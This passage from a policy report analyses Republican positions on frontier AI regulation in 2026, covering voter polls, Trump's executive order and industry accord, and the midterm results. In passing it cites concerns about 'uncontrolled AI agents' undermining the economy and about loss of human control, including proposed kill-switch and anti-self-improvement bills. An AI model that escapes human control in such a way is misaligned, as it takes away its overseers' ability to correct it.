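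There is some evidence that people move from one concern to the other. Paxton wrote about child pornography in June 2025 and had added AGI by November, well before Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington. Joe Allen, Bannon's colleague, thinks politicians lead their supporters to make the same move. He told Woolf that when Blackburn and Greene attack the companies, people who admire them learn "that maybe they should be suspicious". Cox's change is weaker evidence, because he cited the Hugging Face attack, which would explain it without any shared premise.

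Distrust of AI companies does not motivate every Republican who supports frontier AI regulation, however. It did not lead Obernolte to his bill. He says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act will protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". Cruz has spent years defending technology companies against regulation. A coalition built on hostility to Silicon Valley would leave out the Republicans who have done the most to write a federal frontier law, or who had the power to bring one to the Senate floor.

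It is also easier to unite against a bill than for one. In 2025 Greene, the governors, Hawley and the Teamsters union only had to agree on defeating the moratorium. Even then, Blackburn nearly accepted a five-year moratorium with a few exemptions. Exemptions are the obvious way to divide such an alliance, because a lawmaker whose main concern is children can accept a deal that protects child-safety laws but blocks frontier AI laws.

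A conservative coalition for frontier rules would therefore have to reconcile Republicans who want one national standard with those who defend the states. At a Washington conference on 1 December 2026, Fiefia suggested leaving children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and having the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). That is close to what the FRONTIER Act would do. He still opposed a three-year freeze on state laws, since "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he plans to bring back his own frontier bill in Utah next year.

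Industry might not gain much from that bargain. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, told the same audience that companies face conflicting state requirements, citing online safety as his example. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do so. Populist Republicans most want to protect child-safety laws, and Fiefia's plan would leave those laws with the states. The existing frontier laws apply to far fewer companies and impose broadly similar requirements, so a federal law that replaced only those would solve a small part of the problem Schruers described.

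## Republican voters, the 2026 elections and President Trump

Conservatives who want frontier safety rules often say that Republican voters agree with them. Polls from 2026 mostly support this claim on general questions, but they are much less clear about the specific duties in bills like the FRONTIER Act, or about whether those duties would change anyone's vote. Trump accepted voluntary testing but refused new legal duties.

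### What Republican voters told pollsters

The most favorable results came from groups that campaign for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump called off his first testing order. Michael Kleinman, who runs the institute's US policy work, told Kahn that public opinion was "solidifying on both the left and the right". Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* announced a similar poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The announcement is undated but describes the White House as still considering an order, so it was probably published in May too. Neither Rocco nor Kahn gives the sample size or the full questions.

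Other pollsters had less at stake. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran the poll reported by Fox News (2026). The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the University of Georgia conducted the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). The Associated Press and the research center NORC ran the national poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive pollster, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

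| Poll | People asked | Question, in summary | Republicans' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, May 2026 | Republican voters | Should the government test AI models before release? | 79% in favor |
| Future of Life Institute, May 2026 | Republican voters | Should it be able to block models that threaten national security? | 87% in favor |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, spring 2026 | Republican voters | Do you agree with Trump that advanced AI needs some safeguards? | 89% agreed |
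| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put the public interest or innovation first? | 77% public interest |
| Program for Public Consultation, published July 2026 | National sample | Should a new federal agency monitor AI and enforce rules? | 79% in favor |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | National sample | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 61% more |
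| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7–15 October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Should the government do more, instead of companies regulating themselves? | 61% yes |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | About half yes |

Wording accounts for some of the spread. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, more Republicans supported letting the government block a model than supported having it test one, although blocking is more intrusive. The question about blocking mentioned a national security threat, and few people want to defend releasing a model that has just been described to them as one.

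Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republicans whether they agreed with Trump's recent statement on Fox News that there should be some safeguards to stop uncontrolled AI agents from undermining the economy. Attaching Trump's name makes it easier for a Republican to say yes, and "some safeguards" could mean anything from a voluntary scheme to a license. In the same poll, 77 percent favored Trump negotiating AI rules directly with China. In the Fox News poll, about 60 percent of Republicans said the United States should act independently on AI regulation instead of coordinating with other countries. A voter could consistently trust Trump to make a deal and distrust international cooperation, but anyone citing only the 77 percent figure would misjudge how Republicans feel about global rules.

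Detailed poll questions can also show Republican support for policies that conservative leaders reject. The Program for Public Consultation asked about AI used for decisions on health insurance, loans and hiring. Nationally, 78 percent of Republicans wanted such programs to pass a government-designed test, which the question said was partly to make sure they "do not have unintended biases". That is close to the aim of the Colorado law that David Sacks calls woke. The question also dealt with a different subject from bioweapons, so this figure is not evidence of support for frontier testing.

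In each of the two polls with the plainest questions, which mentioned neither a threat nor the president, 61 percent of Republicans favored more regulation. This is a better estimate of general Republican opinion than the figures near 90 percent, though the two polls sampled different groups, one of them in a single state.

Half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. But most people in both parties said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. No published question in these polls asked more directly about loss of control, and someone who wants human control may not support a particular law. Rocco reports that Republican support for outside audits was strong but gives no percentage.

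### Republican concern has fallen

The best long-running poll doesn't fit Kleinman's claim that opinion was solidifying on both sides. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 49 percent of Republicans in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, down from 59 percent in 2023. Over the same period, the share of Democrats rose from 46 percent to 56 percent, and Pew found them more worried than Republicans for the first time.

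Concern fell 14 points among conservative Republicans and rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. This is consistent with committed partisans taking cues from their leaders, though Pew did not test the cause. The conservatives whom Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley most wanted to alarm became less concerned while the two men were campaigning. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, not catastrophe, and did so before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack.

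Trust in the regulator also follows party. Another Fox News (2026) poll, of 1,005 registered voters in January 2026, found that 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, but 57 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had confidence. Many of these supporters were presumably thinking of a government run by Trump. If so, some Republican support for federal testing might not last into a Democratic administration, when a permanent law would matter most to its critics.

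### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after he abandoned the earlier version. In it he rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and ruled out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard (2026). Companies could volunteer a model for government testing up to 30 days before giving it to other partners, a much shorter window than in the May draft.

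Two weeks earlier, Bannon and 60 other Trump allies had sent a letter whose central demand was government approval before release. Trump explicitly refused that demand. The allies did get government testing, which Trump's advisers had nearly abandoned, but the company could decline it.

The administration was already controlling Anthropic's models more tightly than the order would. Press accounts that Kahn cites say the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. The White House did not examine OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely, although tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute found it almost as capable as Mythos. Kahn called the arrangement for Mythos an ad hoc licensing process. The export-control action against Anthropic's Fable 5 came ten days after the order.

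Hawley treated the voluntary testing as a partial success. "I'm glad they are doing it," he told reporters on 15 September, according to Roll Call, adding that he wanted to "put a little more process around it and firm it up". His evaluation bill would go further by making testing compulsory. Describing the bill as a continuation of Trump's policy let Hawley promote it without contradicting Trump, who had called fears of AI a hoax the day before.

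### The September refusal and the accord

On the same day as the "hoax" post, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". That claim has some merit, as Anthropic had learned in June. But those powers were written for other purposes, and an administration can choose whether to use them and against whom. A safeguard that depends on the president's judgment also ends with his term, which should concern Republicans who expect to lose the White House at some point.

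Few Republicans confronted Trump directly. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", Utah's governor Spencer Cox published his letter asking Congress for binding rules, and Bannon spoke beside Bernie Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly. None of the three was on the ballot in November. Mike Rogers, who was, had called for a slowdown in Michigan shortly before Trump's posts. Senate Republicans met for their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, and several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth. The advocates had little influence over the party's agenda even in the week when the subject dominated the news.

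House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a meeting as a substitute for legislation. He said on NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but that he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the laboratories to meet first, Basu reported. The White House lunch on 29 September largely followed this plan. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord there that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

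Frontier safety advocates could plausibly claim only one feature of the accord as a win, the external auditor. Illinois law requires outside audits and the FRONTIER Act would too, and a year earlier a Republican president would probably not have endorsed even the idea. But no official can enforce the accord, so a company's commitment to keep an auditor is only a promise to Trump. The accord fits Johnson's preference for self-policing much better than it fits Hawley's bills or Cox's letter. It could serve as the industry-led first step that Tillis wanted, though Congress had not written any of it into law by December.

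Within days Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", the first of several bodies with similar names. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led much of the response to Mythos, are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton gave the group 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and decide what the federal government is responsible for (Political Wire, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, 2026). Counted from 3 October, the deadline is around 31 January 2027.

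The group's report will be a fair test of whether national-security Republicans have influenced the administration, because several of the group's members come from that side of the government. They would first have to persuade officials who disagree, since *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the group's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

Trump's officials now call AI in general "superintelligence", or SI, a name the president chose. The petition that Bannon signed in 2025 asked for a ban on work toward superintelligence in the word's older, narrower sense. A Republican who repeats that demand may now sound as if he wants to ban all AI.

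### What moved voters in November

Before the summer, few people expected AI to decide elections. In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) reported a survey of 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts, in which 1 percent chose AI as the top priority for Congress and 15 percent chose government corruption. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 5 percent of senior Republican congressional staff named AI or data centers as one of voters' three most important issues, while 93 percent named inflation.

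In NBC News exit polls, 56 percent of voters called the subject a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress, far more than chose it as their top priority in May. The two figures are not directly comparable, because respondents in May had to pick one priority, while exit poll respondents could call any number of issues major. Concern probably did rise somewhat, because the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings came between the polls.

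Reporters also differ on what the NBC question covered. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered AI and data centers together. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, write that it was about data centers, which 23 percent called crucial and 33 percent major. On either description, the poll cannot distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of engineered diseases.

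The local ballot measures all concerned data centers. By Free Press Journal's count, voters in ten states decided 41 of them and went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers count differently, and some results were not final. The measures included bans, moratoriums, limits on energy use and requirements for a public vote before construction. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll in Georgia, opponents of new data centers gave the environment, the quality of life nearby, and the use of water and electricity as their main reasons. A frontier safety law would address none of these concerns, since auditing a model does not change how much power its data center uses.

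Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI read more into the result. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for voters' fear "about being replaced by AI, losing their jobs, losing their livelihoods", along with energy prices and the corruption of technology "oligarchs". He may well be right that data centers have become a symbol, but he did not mention weapons or loss of control.

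CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Most opponents overall backed Democrats. This suggests the issue helped Democrats more with independents and their own supporters than with Republicans.

Large voter surveys suggest that the 2026 elections were more a referendum on Trump than on AI, although Aidan Yao, an investment strategist quoted in Free Press Journal, thought they looked more like a referendum on AI. About 4 in 10 of the roughly 80,000 people in the AP Voter Poll said they had voted to express opposition to Trump, and most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly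 a referendum on Mr. Trump", driven partly by the cost of living. Knox (2026) reported in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that voters in NBC's poll preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration. With an advantage that broad, Democrats would probably have won Congress even if AI had not been an issue.

### Republican supporters who won, lost or left

Individual results are weak evidence of how voters view frontier rules, because the candidates differed much more in other ways. Marsha Blackburn, Byron Donalds and Doug Fiefia won their races, while Tillis is leaving the Senate. Mike Rogers lost Michigan's Senate race to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence.

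Both candidates in Michigan wanted AI to slow down, so Rogers's defeat does not show that voters rejected the idea. Two Texas Republicans also lost after changing their positions on data centers: Ken Paxton, the attorney general, and Greg Abbott, the governor, who had stopped new state permits. Abbott's Democratic opponent complained that his pause existed "in name only".

The newcomers who have made frontier safety a priority are mostly Democrats. Crowell & Moring lists El-Sayed and Scott Wiener among them, and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Manny Rutinel of Colorado wants independent reviews before major model releases. The new Republican it quotes, Jace Yarbrough of Texas, spoke of the need to "beat China to the punch on AI investment". This is a small sample, but it fits the other evidence that Republican support comes from particular legislators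 and has not become a common position among the party's candidates.

### The party color of AI safety after the election

Before November, neither party had a clear advantage with the public on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults from 6 to 12 July and found that 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI policy. The AP-NORC poll in October found that few Americans thought either party handled the issue better. Republicans could still win people over on AI, but Democrats now control the agenda that will shape people's impressions.

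How Republicans respond will depend heavily on which bill Democrats put first. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and companies could not even fine-tune such models during the pause. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill against models that improve themselves. If Democrats started with these proposals, Republicans could easily oppose them as a bloc, and many voters would then see AI safety as the Democrats' plan to stop AI. A vote on Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill or the FRONTIER Act would force Republicans to take sides on proposals that some of their own members helped to write.

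The states may settle the question sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Those states could pass frontier AI laws without any Republican votes. Even if Republicans there supported the bills, as nearly all did in Illinois, Democratic governors would sign them and take the credit.

In the lame-duck session, Republicans moved faster on electricity costs than on catastrophic AI risks. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill sponsored by Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, that would also protect ratepayers from the energy costs of data centers. No frontier AI bill had reached a vote in either chamber.

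Some conservative advocates used the defeat to attack the party's alliance with the technology industry, whose donors had given Republican campaign groups more than $600 million. Miller and Morris report their comments in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, an article in Arabic. Steinhauser urged the party to send the technology magnates back to Silicon Valley and keep its distance from Elon Musk, Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Amy Kremer of Humans First accused Republicans of gambling on big AI money and ignoring their voters. Janet Kelly, a Virginia Republican who leads a conservative group in favor of regulation, said voters expected quick action. In these remarks, Steinhauser and Kremer blamed donors, advisers and the party in general, but did not name Trump, who had made the decisions they objected to.

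Laura Loomer, a far-right influencer and Trump ally, drew a different lesson from the same defeat. She predicted that the technology giants would go back to supporting the radical left, and reminded her followers that Meta had once banned Trump. People who share her view might be easy to recruit against AI companies, but her complaint was about loyalty and censorship, which a frontier safety bill would not address.

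Trump did not change course. Two days after the election, the Justice Department announced a "Super Intelligence" task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters, Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. The White House did postpone the first meeting of an AI advisory group until 13 November, according to HotNews.ro's *Mișcare în forță a democraților după alegerile din SUA*, which cites Reuters. Sacks is one of the group's two chairs, and its members include Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen. HotNews.ro does not name any of the conservative advocates of frontier rules as part of the group. Trump then wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would work with states that wanted to profit from it. "They are GOLD," he wrote, "and only foolish leadership will say 'NO'".
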